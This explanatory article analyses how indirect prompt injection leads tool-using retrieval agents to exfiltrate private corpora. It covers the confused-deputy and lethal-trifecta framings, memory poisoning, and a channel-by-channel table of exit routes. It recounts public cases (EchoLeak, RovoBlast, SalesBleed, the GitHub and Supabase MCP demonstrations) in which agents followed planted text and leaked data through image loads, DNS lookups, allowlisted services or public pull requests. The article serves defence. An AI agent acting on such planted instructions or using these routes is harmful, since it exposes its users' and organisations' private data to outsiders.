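# How planted instructions can make AI retrieval agents send private documents out, and what limits them

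## What is a retrieval agent with tools, and what counts as stealing its corpus?

A retrieval agent is a language model that searches a collection of documents for a user and can call tools over several steps. It can read the results of one search, then search again, open a web page, write a file or send a message. Organisations connect these agents to their wikis, mailboxes and ticket systems so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language. The private documents, messages and records an agent can search are its corpus. Some of the text an agent reads comes from outsiders, who can plant instructions in it. The agent may follow those instructions and use its tools to send parts of the corpus out. Security researchers call planting instructions this way indirect prompt injection. Exfiltration is moving private data to where an unauthorised party can read it.

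Retrieval agents grew out of a simpler design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software picks some passages once and passes them to the model with the user's question. In agentic retrieval, as *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) describes it, search is a tool, and the model chooses when and how many times to use it. Organisations have good reason to want this, because it can improve search results. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), Suresh, Mak and colleagues tested a company-search agent from Microsoft on hard questions over long web pages. The agent scored nearly 50% for ranking a right document first, compared with about 8% for a single search, but it processed about 2.6 times as much text.

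### The agent's loop

Suppose a company has an assistant that searches 40,000 wiki pages, support tickets and emails. It has five tools: corpus search, web fetch, file creation, email, and webhook notification. A webhook automatically sends an HTTP message to a set address when an event occurs, such as a note to a chat channel when a report is ready. The assistant reaches the emails and tickets through connectors, which give it access to outside services. An account manager asks it whether a customer's complaint about a faulty pump is a known problem, and requests a summary for the team.

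1. The question enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes. The company's standing instructions and descriptions of the five tools are already there.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names corpus search and gives some search terms.
3. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the search.
4. The harness adds the passages it found to the context: two tickets, a wiki page, an email from the customer.
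5. The model reads the longer context and proposes another call. One ticket mentions a service bulletin on the pump maker's website, so this time it asks for a web fetch. The harness fetches the page and adds its text as well.
6. The loop goes round until the model writes an answer instead of a call. By then the assistant may also have saved the summary as a file and emailed it to the team.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a request, and other software does the searching and sending. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, and adds that one reply from the model may contain several calls and that the application can continue for as many rounds as the task needs. Ordinary code could therefore always refuse a request before carrying it out. Who controls that code varies by tool.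 For some tools, including web search and web fetch, Anthropic runs the calls on its own servers, and the customer's software usually can't inspect them until they have finished.

In one search call, the Microsoft agent's model may try five phrasings, each returning up to ten results, mostly short snippets. Other tools search for keywords inside a document or open up to 1,800 lines at once. The harness stops the loop after 15 rounds by default, though the agents that Suresh and colleagues tested needed only four or five calls per question on average. When the context nears its size limit, the model must summarise what it has found, and the harness removes passages the model did not mark for keeping. These tools read documents or tidy the context, and none sends anything to an outsider. The company assistant has simpler versions of the same reading tools, plus four tools that can reach beyond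 the corpus.

### Indirect prompt injection

By step five, the account manager's request, the company's standing instructions and a stranger's web page are all in the model's context. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security weaknesses of such applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in the data. Models often follow these instructions, though far from always.

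The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people mostly pictured a user typing the hostile text into a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues studied what happens when someone other than the user writes it, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They named this indirect prompt injection and tested it on mock assistants built with GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. The assistants could search, retrieve web addresses, read and send email, look through an address book and store notes, abilities similar to those of the company assistant. They prepared all the content in advance, and no request reached a real system.

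In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an incoming email made the assistant read the address book and forward the message to the contacts, so it could spread between mailboxes. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the note and came back under the attacker's control. Planted instructions also steered Bing Chat, a real product at the time. The researchers noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the steps.

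These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible against the models of early 2023, but they didn't include success rates. In one variant, text hidden in software packages could influence a code-completion tool, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and can do this without access to the recruiter's system. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The comparison fits the company assistant well, because a stranger who cannot open the wiki is trying to use the assistant's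 access to it.

### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

The attacker in this setting can place text where the agent will read it. NIST calls this ability "resource control", meaning control over documents or web pages that a model takes in while it runs. The attacker cannot log in, put questions to the agent, or change the company's standing instructions. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), which tests an agent that handles a fictional user's online banking, similarly assumes that the attacker can tamper with the data but not with the system's instructions, and that the user's own request is honest. The account manager has likewise done nothing wrong or careless, and may get a good summary of the pump problem while the attack runs.

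An attack succeeds when private text reaches a place the attacker can read. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had an internal knowledge base and a tool for reading websites. The knowledge base held budget details for a made-up project, and a web page the researchers controlled carried the planted instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached their server.

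This standard is stricter than asking whether the model obeyed. Suppose planted text leads the company assistant to search for salary tables and propose emailing them to a stranger, but the harness refuses to send the email. The model obeyed, but the company lost nothing. If the assistant instead saves the tables to a file that anyone with the link can open, and the attacker has the link, that counts as exfiltration even before the attacker opens the file.

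Sending out any amount of the corpus counts as stealing it, though the harm depends heavily on how much is sent. In the test by Rall and colleagues, one budget figure is enough. "Stealing the corpus" therefore covers everything from a single line of an email to a large share of the 40,000 documents, and a reader can't tell from a success rate alone how much was taken. Damage that sends no document out falls outside the definition, even if it is serious. For example, if planted text makes the assistant give the account manager a false answer, NIST calls that an integrity violation.

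### Where planted text gets in

A corpus is private if only certain people may read it, regardless of who wrote it. A good part of a company's private records comes from outsiders.

Email is the plainest case, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. Greshake and colleagues classed email as an active route because the attacker delivers the text. Support tickets are similar, since the ticket system stores whatever problem a customer, or someone posing as one, describes. A sales-lead form on a public website adds whatever a visitor types to the customer database. OpenAI's explanation of how to organise tools uses the example of an agent with one search tool for customer records and another for support tickets, and strangers can add text to both the records and the tickets.

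Greshake and colleagues call web pages and shared documents passive routes, because the attacker leaves the text somewhere and the agent picks it up. A web page doesn't have to enter the corpus, because the web fetch tool brings it straight into the context, next to any private passages the agent has already collected. In *Data Exfiltration Using Indirect Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2023) relayed a demonstration in which a web page that a user had added as a source put the user's private documents at risk. Shared documents include files that suppliers, applicants and partners send, like the CV in the recruiting example. Planted text can also reach the agent when a user copies it from a website and pastes it into the chat without reading it closely.

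None of this text does anything while it sits in storage. It can affect the model only once it is in the context, and for text in the corpus that means the search has to return it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, write the usual search step as

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

Here q is the question and D is the corpus of documents D₁, D₂ and so on. E turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and σ measures how close two such lists are. The search scores every document against the question, and the model receives only the k documents with the highest scores.

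With k at ten, one search of the company's corpus shows the model ten items out of 40,000. Even if the assistant worked under the Microsoft agent's limits and spent all 15 rounds searching, with five phrasings each time, it would see at most 750 results, under 2% of the corpus. Like most documents, a planted one plays no part in most answers. But it stays in the corpus until somebody deletes it, and every new question brings a new search that could retrieve it.

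Experiments often leave this step out. Rall and colleagues sent their agent directly to the web page with the planted text because they wanted to study what the model does after reading it. That design suits their question, but the resulting success rates apply only to attacks in which the agent has already read the text. The chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is lower, by an amount that depends on the corpus and on what people ask.

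### When the user is the attacker

A corpus can also leak through the agent's answers to someone who only asks questions. NIST lists this attacker's ability separately, as "query access". *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who sees only the agent's final answers and wants to rebuild the collection behind one of its search tools, such as the clinical guidelines behind a medical assistant, perhaps to set up a competing service. Across six collections, the paper's method recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them.

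Those large numbers describe a different problem. The user in that study is allowed to ask questions and receive answers, and abuses that access by collecting enough answers to reproduce the source. Here, the account manager is entitled to read the documents, but the person who planted the text has no right to read any of them. A company can deal with the user in the study by limiting how many questions one user asks, or by closing the account. But someone who filed a poisoned support ticket has no account with the assistant, and the company's own staff ask the questions that set off the attack.

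Tran and colleagues' classification of the research reflects this split. It places instructions planted in documents among attacks on the accuracy of answers, while the privacy attacks it describes mostly work through an attacker's own questions. This division is natural for a system that can only answer, because planted text can spoil the answer, but the answer goes back to the person who asked. Once the agent can send email or fetch a web address of its own choosing, planted text also threatens privacy.

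## Why does giving the agent tools put more of the corpus at risk?

The assistant would be a retrieval-only chatbot if the company removed its four outgoing tools and limited it to one search per question. A planted support ticket could not make that chatbot look up anything else. An agent with tools can read far more in one task, act with the company's permissions, and send what it has read to other people.

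### How much the agent can read

Suppose, as an illustration, that the company's search returns eight passages at a time. The chatbot searches once, so one question exposes at most eight passages. An assistant that searches 20 times during a task can collect at most 160. If R₁ is the set of passages from the first search, R₂ the set from the next and so on, with s searches of k passages each, then

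|R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₛ| ≤ s × k

The two sides are equal only if no passage turns up twice. Searches on related questions tend to overlap, so the true figure is usually lower. A call budget also lowers it. The Microsoft agent's default limit of 15 rounds, with one search per round, would cut the ceiling from 160 passages to 120. Context size limits how much text the model can hold at once, and therefore how much it can put into one message. It limits the total less, because an agent could send some passages out, drop them from its context and carry on searching.

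Even 160 passages are a tiny part of the corpus, but tools can also let an attacker influence which passages the agent reads. The chatbot searches with the account manager's question, so apart from the planted ticket, it finds mostly passages about pumps. The assistant writes its own search terms, and after reading planted text it may search for what an attacker wants, such as salary tables. Eight passages of the attacker's choosing could do more harm than 160 about pumps. With a tool that opens whole documents, the agent can also read more than the bound allows, since one short snippet can lead it to a long file.

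An agent can also work out something sensitive from passages that are harmless on their own. By combining customer records, tickets and messages, it may infer a commercially sensitive fact that none of them states, and that fact may be short enough to fit in one sentence of an email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, compares this to an old attack on statistical databases, in which someone combines the results of permitted queries to work out a protected fact. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its present task needs, does not prevent this if the company applies it to each tool separately. The review lists limits on cumulative reading among the main unsolved gaps.

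### Whose permissions the agent uses

A chatbot needs permission only to read. The company assistant can also send email, create files and post notifications, and anyone who gets it to follow their instructions can use those permissions too.

This is the confused-deputy problem, which programmers encountered long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

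Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had one permission from the staff, for the statistics, and another from the user, for the debugging output, but no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and someone without access to the billing records could not provide one for them.

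For the company assistant, a stranger's ticket plays the same role as the file name at Tymshare. Surapani and colleagues note several differences in the agent's case. The model's decisions are probabilistic, so the same ticket may work one day and fail the next. Authority passes through users, operators, agents and outside services, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as a direct command. In the post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, unlike the compiler, it has no certain way to tell what each part of its input is.

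Capabilities cannot make the model distinguish its user's instructions from planted ones, but they can leave it with less to misuse. If the harness gives the assistant access to one customer's tickets and nothing else, the assistant cannot use that access to open the payroll folder, even if planted text tells it to. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call may go to a particular recipient or account, so developers have to add that check themselves.

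The damage also depends on whose account the agent uses. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents and found that workplace assistants mostly borrow the user's login, while business-process agents usually have their own accounts. With a borrowed login, an agent following planted text can reach whatever the account manager can read, and the theft will be logged under the account manager's name. With a separate account, the theft is logged under the agent's name, but the agent may be able to open documents that the account manager cannot.

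This last possibility creates a different confused deputy, in which the user is the one who gains. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a person or program and something it may access:

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

For example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches it. Making the agent use the employee's permissions prevents this, but planted text can still make the agent send out documents that the employee is entitled to read.

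Old mistakes in document permissions make either arrangement worse. If someone once accidentally shared a salary folder with all staff, the account manager might never come across it, but the assistant's search can find it in seconds.

### Where the output can go

The chatbot's answer goes to the account manager's screen, but the assistant has many more ways to send data out. Even displaying an answer can be unsafe, because the software that displays it may contact outside sites. This happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed.

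In the example, the wiki, the tickets and the mailbox are three private sources. Web fetch, file creation, email and webhooks are four tools that can carry data out. If the company adds a fifth, which posts replies to customers' tickets, data from any source can leave through any of the five tools, making 3 × 5 = 15 source-to-exit pairs. Removing one tool then removes three pairs, while disconnecting a source, such as the mailbox, removes five.

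Fifteen pairs is also an upper bound. A webhook that can only post to a staff chat channel can't send documents outside the company, and a new file exposes data only if an outsider can open it. Having 15 pairs doesn't make theft 15 times as likely as having one, since some are much easier to use than others and the attacker needs only one. The pairs are most useful as a list of paths for the company to check.

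Checking each tool call separately would miss the theft, because staff read sensitive files and send emails every day. Surapani and colleagues use this example to argue that software should consider what an agent has already read before allowing the next call.

Neelou and colleagues report that one feature, whether an agent can execute tools, explains 76% of the variation in their scores for how much damage an attacker could do. They scored both the feature and the damage themselves, so the figure does not measure actual losses. But it fits the arithmetic above, in which each new tool adds a way for data from every source to leave.

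### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that data theft becomes possible when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The retrieval-only chatbot has the first and, once someone files a planted ticket, the second, so letting it send email would give it all three.

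One tool can supply more than one part. A mailbox holds both private messages and text from outsiders, and most mail tools can also send, so connecting one may be enough. Willison was especially worried about people who combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. No single maker controls the combination. Willison linked to more than a dozen demonstrations against well-known products and noted that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That fix doesn't protect someone who later connects another tool that can send data out.

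The trifecta describes an agent's setup. Aim Labs, the research team that found EchoLeak, proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what goes wrong while the agent is running (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). (Zero-click means that the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.) A scope violation happens when instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. For example, an assistant may use a supplier's email to learn about a pump, but instructions in that email should not determine what it does with the company's salary data. Ravia compares an email that does this to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to fetch things for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again.

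Ravia wants the narrower term because narrow terms help engineers build defences. For example, "buffer overflow" covers a family of memory bugs, but a stack canary protects against one of them, the stack overflow.

A scope violation can occur without any theft, as when a planted ticket makes the chatbot add irrelevant private details to an answer that only the account manager sees. An agent can also have all three parts of the trifecta for years without being attacked. A company can find the trifecta by checking its settings, but to find a scope violation it has to trace an action back to the text that prompted it. This is difficult because legitimate work can look much the same. When a customer writes to ask whether a pump has a known fault, the assistant should search internal records, even though an outsider's message prompted the search. Whether this is a violation depends on what the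 account manager's request covers, and people rarely spell out their requests that precisely.

### Is the trifecta too coarse?

Neelou and colleagues found all three parts in 98 of their 100 agents, so a warning about the combination gives a buyer little help in choosing between products. The figure may be somewhat high because they count any ability to execute tools as the third part, while Willison's version requires a way to send data out. They also attribute the low risk scores of some chatbots and analytics agents to a missing part, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only two agents lacked one. Still, most useful enterprise agents probably have all three. For example, an assistant that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their records and reply.

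The trifecta also doesn't capture differences of degree. If the company removed webhooks and ticket replies, the number of pairs in the illustration would fall from 15 to nine, but the assistant would still have all three parts of the trifecta. TechTarget's *The agentic AI lethal trifecta* points out that analysts often define the term with different sets of three.

Blue41, which sells monitoring for agents, objects in *Beyond the lethal trifecta* that the trifecta covers only data theft. It gives the example of an insurer whose agent reads a claim with planted instructions and approves a payout. No private data leaves, but the insurer loses money. This is a good reason not to treat the trifecta as a complete guide to agent security, though it matters less for the question of how documents get out. Blue41 prefers to map every source of data and every place where data can end up or cause an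 action. The trifecta is one path on that map, from untrusted text through private data to an outside destination. Each of the 15 pairs is the last part of that path for one source and one tool.

The trifecta is most useful for showing what to cut for a particular task. Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, argues that removing one of the parts is the only reliable protection, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. The pump question requires the tickets, the customer's email and the maker's bulletin, but not messages to strangers. The company could run the web fetch in a separate session with no private data, then let the main session send its summary only to the team. Replying to a customer is harder because the reply has to leave the company. For that task, the company could limit the assistant to that customer's records, which keeps all three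 parts but puts far fewer documents at risk. Where a task needs all three in one session, Meta's *Practical AI agent security* calls for supervision, such as human approval.

Such cuts have to be maintained. Neelou and colleagues observe that the lower-risk agents in their sample lack part of the trifecta and have no special defence against it, so adding one connector can bring the risk back.

### When planted text outlives the session

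Keeping web pages and private data in separate sessions works only if nothing carries text from one to the other. Many agents now have long-term memory, which saves notes about users and past work for later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) models this memory as a store with one function that turns the context into saved entries and another that selects entries matching a later query. The agent does not check an entry's source when retrieving it. In tests on two agents, attacks through memory succeeded about half the time on average.

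Suppose the company assistant reads a supplier's web page on Monday, in a session with no private data, and saves planted text from the page as a note. On Thursday, the account manager asks about confidential contracts in a session with no outside content. The assistant retrieves the note, which puts untrusted text alongside private data. If the assistant can also send email, the trifecta is complete, even though the company had kept private data and outside content in separate sessions.

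Greshake and colleagues showed a simple version of this in 2023 with saved notes, and newer models remain vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store false memories about their users. The assistants saved them in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures cover only saving, and for an attack to work, the assistant must also retrieve the memory later and act on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) followed planted text through all of these stages in 155 multi-session scenarios. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but the effect on later behaviour varied widely between them.

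Routine memory maintenance does not reliably remove the planted text. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), planted instructions could survive when the memory system shortened, summarised or ranked its entries, and the agent could still seem useful on normal tasks. The paper recommends recording the origin of every entry and checking any tool call that a retrieved memory has influenced. Neelou and colleagues also recommend that companies log each write to memory as a security event. Such a log would help with the clean-up, because someone still has to find and delete the note after the supplier's page is blocked.

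## By which routes can the data leave?

An outbound channel is any action by the agent, or by software that handles its output, that can carry data to an outsider. Besides its four outgoing tools, the company assistant has channels that nobody installed to send data. For example, its answers can include pictures that the browser loads from outside sites.

The channels fall into three groups, according to what sends the data. In a direct request, the agent's tool or program contacts the outside system. In rendered output, the agent writes an answer, and the user's browser or app contacts the outside system while displaying it. In a deferred channel, the agent only writes something, such as a file or a ticket reply, and another system or person later causes the data to leave. This matters for defence because a control can only stop data that passes through it. For example, the harness can refuse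 a web fetch by the agent, but the user's browser or app loads a picture without going through the harness.

The last column of the table names products in which security researchers demonstrated each route, where a clear public case exists.

| Group | Route | What sends the data | Where a control could sit | Public case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Web fetch or browsing | The fetch tool or the agent's browser | The harness, or the tool provider's server | Atlassian Rovo; Google Antigravity |
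| Direct request | Search query | The search tool, which passes the terms to a search company | The harness | No clear case |
| Direct request | API call | The harness, or a program the agent runs | A gateway that checks both the service and the account | Claude Cowork |
| Direct request | DNS lookup | Software that looks up website names | The network's DNS server, and the filter on the agent's output | Salesforce Agentforce (SalesBleed) |
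| Direct request | Executed code | The program, from inside its sandbox | Network rules around the sandbox | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
| Rendered output | Image | The user's browser or app | The app's output filter, and its rules on where images may come from | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) |
| Rendered output | Link preview | The chat or mail service that builds the preview | That service's preview settings | Few detailed cases |
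| Deferred channel | Saved file | The file store, when someone opens or copies the file | Sharing settings | Few detailed cases |
| Deferred channel | Message | The mail or chat service | Checks on recipients and channel members | Microsoft Copilot Cowork |
| Deferred channel | Ticket | The ticket system, when the customer reads the reply | Read-only access for the agent | Supabase's MCP server |
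| Deferred channel | Public repository | The hosting site, when anyone opens the page | A limit of one repository per session | GitHub's MCP server |
| Deferred channel | Webhook | The system in which the event occurs | The webhook's address and content settings | No clear case |

### Direct requests

A web fetch sends data as well as receiving it. To load a page, the fetch tool sends the page's address to a server, and whoever runs the server can record that address. If planted text gets the model to include private data in the address, the data has already left by the time the page arrives.

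An agent that can browse freely has even more ways to send data out. Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for searching a company's tickets, documents and code, along with connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the security firm Varonis could put instructions into Rovo's chat box through a crafted link. An employee who clicked the link while logged in saw no warning. Rovo could then retrieve internal material and use its research agent, which browses websites over several steps, to post the material outside the company. In the logs, this activity looked like ordinary research.

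Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, which needed one click and delivered its instructions in a link instead of a document. An attacker could probably have used the research agent to send data out just as well with instructions planted in a ticket. Customers cannot remove Rovo completely, so Varonis advised them to disconnect services they don't use and turn off browsing agents that teams don't need. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a separate weakness, in which text planted in outside content could make Rovo send out tickets and documents through a web request. Atlassian had not fixed it when PromptArmor published in August 2026.

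A fetch tool that refuses addresses the model has made up closes the simplest version of this route, but the model can still leak information through its choice of permitted addresses. Apart from links on pages it had already fetched, Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had noticed this exception for links. Paul built a site with many links and gave Claude a false reason to follow the ones that matched facts about its user. The site's records then revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

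If a page offers n links, following one of them gives the site's owner up to

log₂ n bits

of information. With 32 links, each request carries at most five bits, so a short name takes about ten requests, while a long document would take thousands. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

A search query also leaves the company, but it goes to the search provider, where an outsider normally cannot read it, so it is a weak route unless the attacker runs the search service or can see its records. Documented thefts through a query alone are hard to find. In the test by Rall and colleagues, for example, the secret left through a tool for reading websites. A company that turns off web search should check whether its assistant can still open web pages.

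Data can also leave through Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which are easier to miss. Software normally uses DNS to translate a website's name into a numerical address before contacting the site. The query can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can see which name was looked up even if the software never visits the site. A filter that blocks the visit may still let the lookup through.

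Researchers at Zenity Labs used DNS in an attack they called SalesBleed, which targeted Salesforce's Agentforce agents, which work with customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack began with text planted in a public sales-lead form. When an agent later processed the lead as part of its normal work, the text made it look up other customers' records and send out company names and deal sizes. The attacker never logged in, and no employee had to click anything. Zenity said the same agent could usually query accounts and contacts too.

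Salesforce already had a control called Trusted URLs, which removes links to unapproved sites from an agent's output, but the DNS technique got past it. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18, five weeks before Zenity published. Poireault lists the agent's ability to display links and images among the conditions for the attack, so the lookups may have come from the software that displayed the answer. If they did, SalesBleed is partly a case of data leaving through rendered output.

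Salesforce had introduced Trusted URLs after ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack that started from the same kind of form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that in April 2026 Capsule Security found that attackers could also use public forms to steal data through Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that both companies issued patches. Within about a year, three research teams used public forms to reach Agentforce data. Companies want strangers to fill in these forms, so attackers can still submit instructions through them after a company blocks one route for data to leave.

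Some agents write and run programs, which can use several of these routes at once. The programs usually run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The harness can inspect the request to run a program, but one approved request may lead to hundreds of network connections. Network rules for the sandbox therefore matter more than a check on the tool call, and they have to cover DNS as well as web traffic. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, reported that DNS could carry data out of the sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents.

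### Rendered output

Chat applications usually display the model's text as a formatted page, which can include pictures. To show a picture stored on another site, the browser requests it from that site, and the picture's address can carry data just as a fetched page's address can. The agent makes no tool call that the harness could block. The request comes from the account manager's own computer and requires nothing from them beyond reading the answer.

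Zenity dates the technique to June 2023, when the independent researcher Johann Rehberger used it against a Bing agent. It still worked two years later in EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The application's developer can remove external images from answers before displaying them. The developer can also set a content security policy, which allows the browser to load a page's images, scripts and other content only from listed sites. This can block the route only if outsiders cannot collect data at any of those sites, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

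An ordinary link in an answer leaks data only if someone clicks it, which gives the account manager a chance to notice something odd. Link previews can leak data without a click, because many chat services load a linked page as soon as a message arrives to show its title and a picture beneath the message. The chat company's server makes the request, so neither the harness nor the browser's policy applies. Public reports describe far fewer thefts through previews than through images, possibly because previews depend on the settings of a separate service, which researchers don't always include when they test an agent.

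### Choosing the destination and reading what arrives

An API call is a request from one program to another program's service, for example to upload a file or add a calendar entry. Companies use API calls and webhooks for many legitimate purposes, so removing them is often impractical. They can leak data in two different ways.

Sometimes the model can choose the destination. If the company assistant's notification tool accepts any web address, planted text can supply the attacker's address, and the tool will deliver the message there. The company can prevent this by storing the address in the tool's settings and letting the model write only the message. An allowlist gives the model more freedom, since it can choose among approved destinations.

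In other cases the company has approved the destination, but outsiders can read what arrives there. Imagine that the notification tool can post only to one staff chat channel, and that a colleague once invited a supplier into the channel. The address is correct, the company chose it, and the supplier can read every message. Let A be the allowlist, R(a) the set of people who can read what arrives at destination a, and P(d) the set of people allowed to read document d. Sending d to a passes the allowlist but leaks the document when

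a ∈ A, but R(a) ⊄ P(d)

The allowlist tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires knowing who can read what arrives at each approved address, which often isn't clear from the web address itself.

This mistake has appeared in several products. The email application Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms, and anyone can create a form and read what it collects. Superhuman has fixed this. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account. In November 2025, Willison described a demonstration by PromptArmor in which a web page could make Google's coding tool Antigravity send credentials and code to a request-logging service on the tool's default allowlist. Google listed this type of theft as a known issue that it was working to fix.

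All three allowlists named a site or service, but the danger came from a particular form, account or log that belonged to an outsider. A gateway could narrow the rule by also checking the account, for example by permitting uploads to a cloud service only with the company's own credentials. That works where every request identifies an account, but not for a public form that accepts submissions from anyone.

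ForcedLeak shows that after a company approves an address, the people who receive data sent there can also change. Salesforce's policy still permitted a site whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves. The entry would have looked fine when someone added it. Salesforce later corrected the policy.

### Deferred channels

Email can act as either a direct request or a deferred channel. If planted text makes the company assistant email a stranger, the tool call includes the stranger's address, which the harness can check against a list of permitted recipients. A draft, a message to a shared mailbox or a post in a channel with outside members is harder to judge, because the data leaves only when someone sends, forwards or reads it. Even a message to the user can leak data. In May 2026, Willison relayed a report that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages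 to a user's own inbox that leaked data when the user opened them.

A file can hold far more data than an address or a domain name, so the assistant could copy a whole contract, or a hundred of them, into one saved file. A short link can be just as damaging, because some file stores create links that let anyone download a document without logging in. Sending out such a link exposes the whole document, even through a route that can carry only a little data.

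The best-documented deferred channel is a public software repository. GitHub hosts both public and private repositories. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem with a public project, or a pull request to propose a change. GitHub also provides an MCP server, a connector built to the Model Context Protocol, which gives agents access to a user's account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an agent with this connector could publish its user's private information.

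The researchers created an account with a public repository and several private ones. They planted text in an issue on the public repository, then had the account's owner ask an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

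The connector had no bug. The owner had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the agent used both permissions in one session, as Hardy's compiler did with its two files. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone, and suggested limiting each session to one repository. That limit would have blocked this theft because the agent had started in the public repository, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a fix from one to another.

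In August 2025, as one of several partial measures in response, GitHub began scanning the connector's tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025). The scan blocks any call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to proceed. A salary is private but doesn't look like a password, so the scan would probably not have stopped the demonstration. GitHub warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other kinds of data.

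That December, GitHub (2025) also began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. This helps against text a human reader would miss, but instructions written in plain sight can still get through. In public repositories, an optional lockdown mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the project's code. Much of the value of a public issue list comes from strangers who report problems, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had called an earlier, similar proposal crude because it would probably filter out many useful contributions.

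According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, when several people shared one server, lockdown mode could use one person's permissions to decide what to show another, and could therefore pass outsiders' text to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* lists version 1.1.2 as the fix.

A support ticket can carry data out as a public repository can, though usually only the customer who filed the ticket can read the reply. Supabase hosts databases for software developers, and its MCP server lets coding agents query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a scenario from the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. The agent reads a private table of access tokens and adds the tokens to that ticket as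 a new message, where the attacker who filed it can read them.

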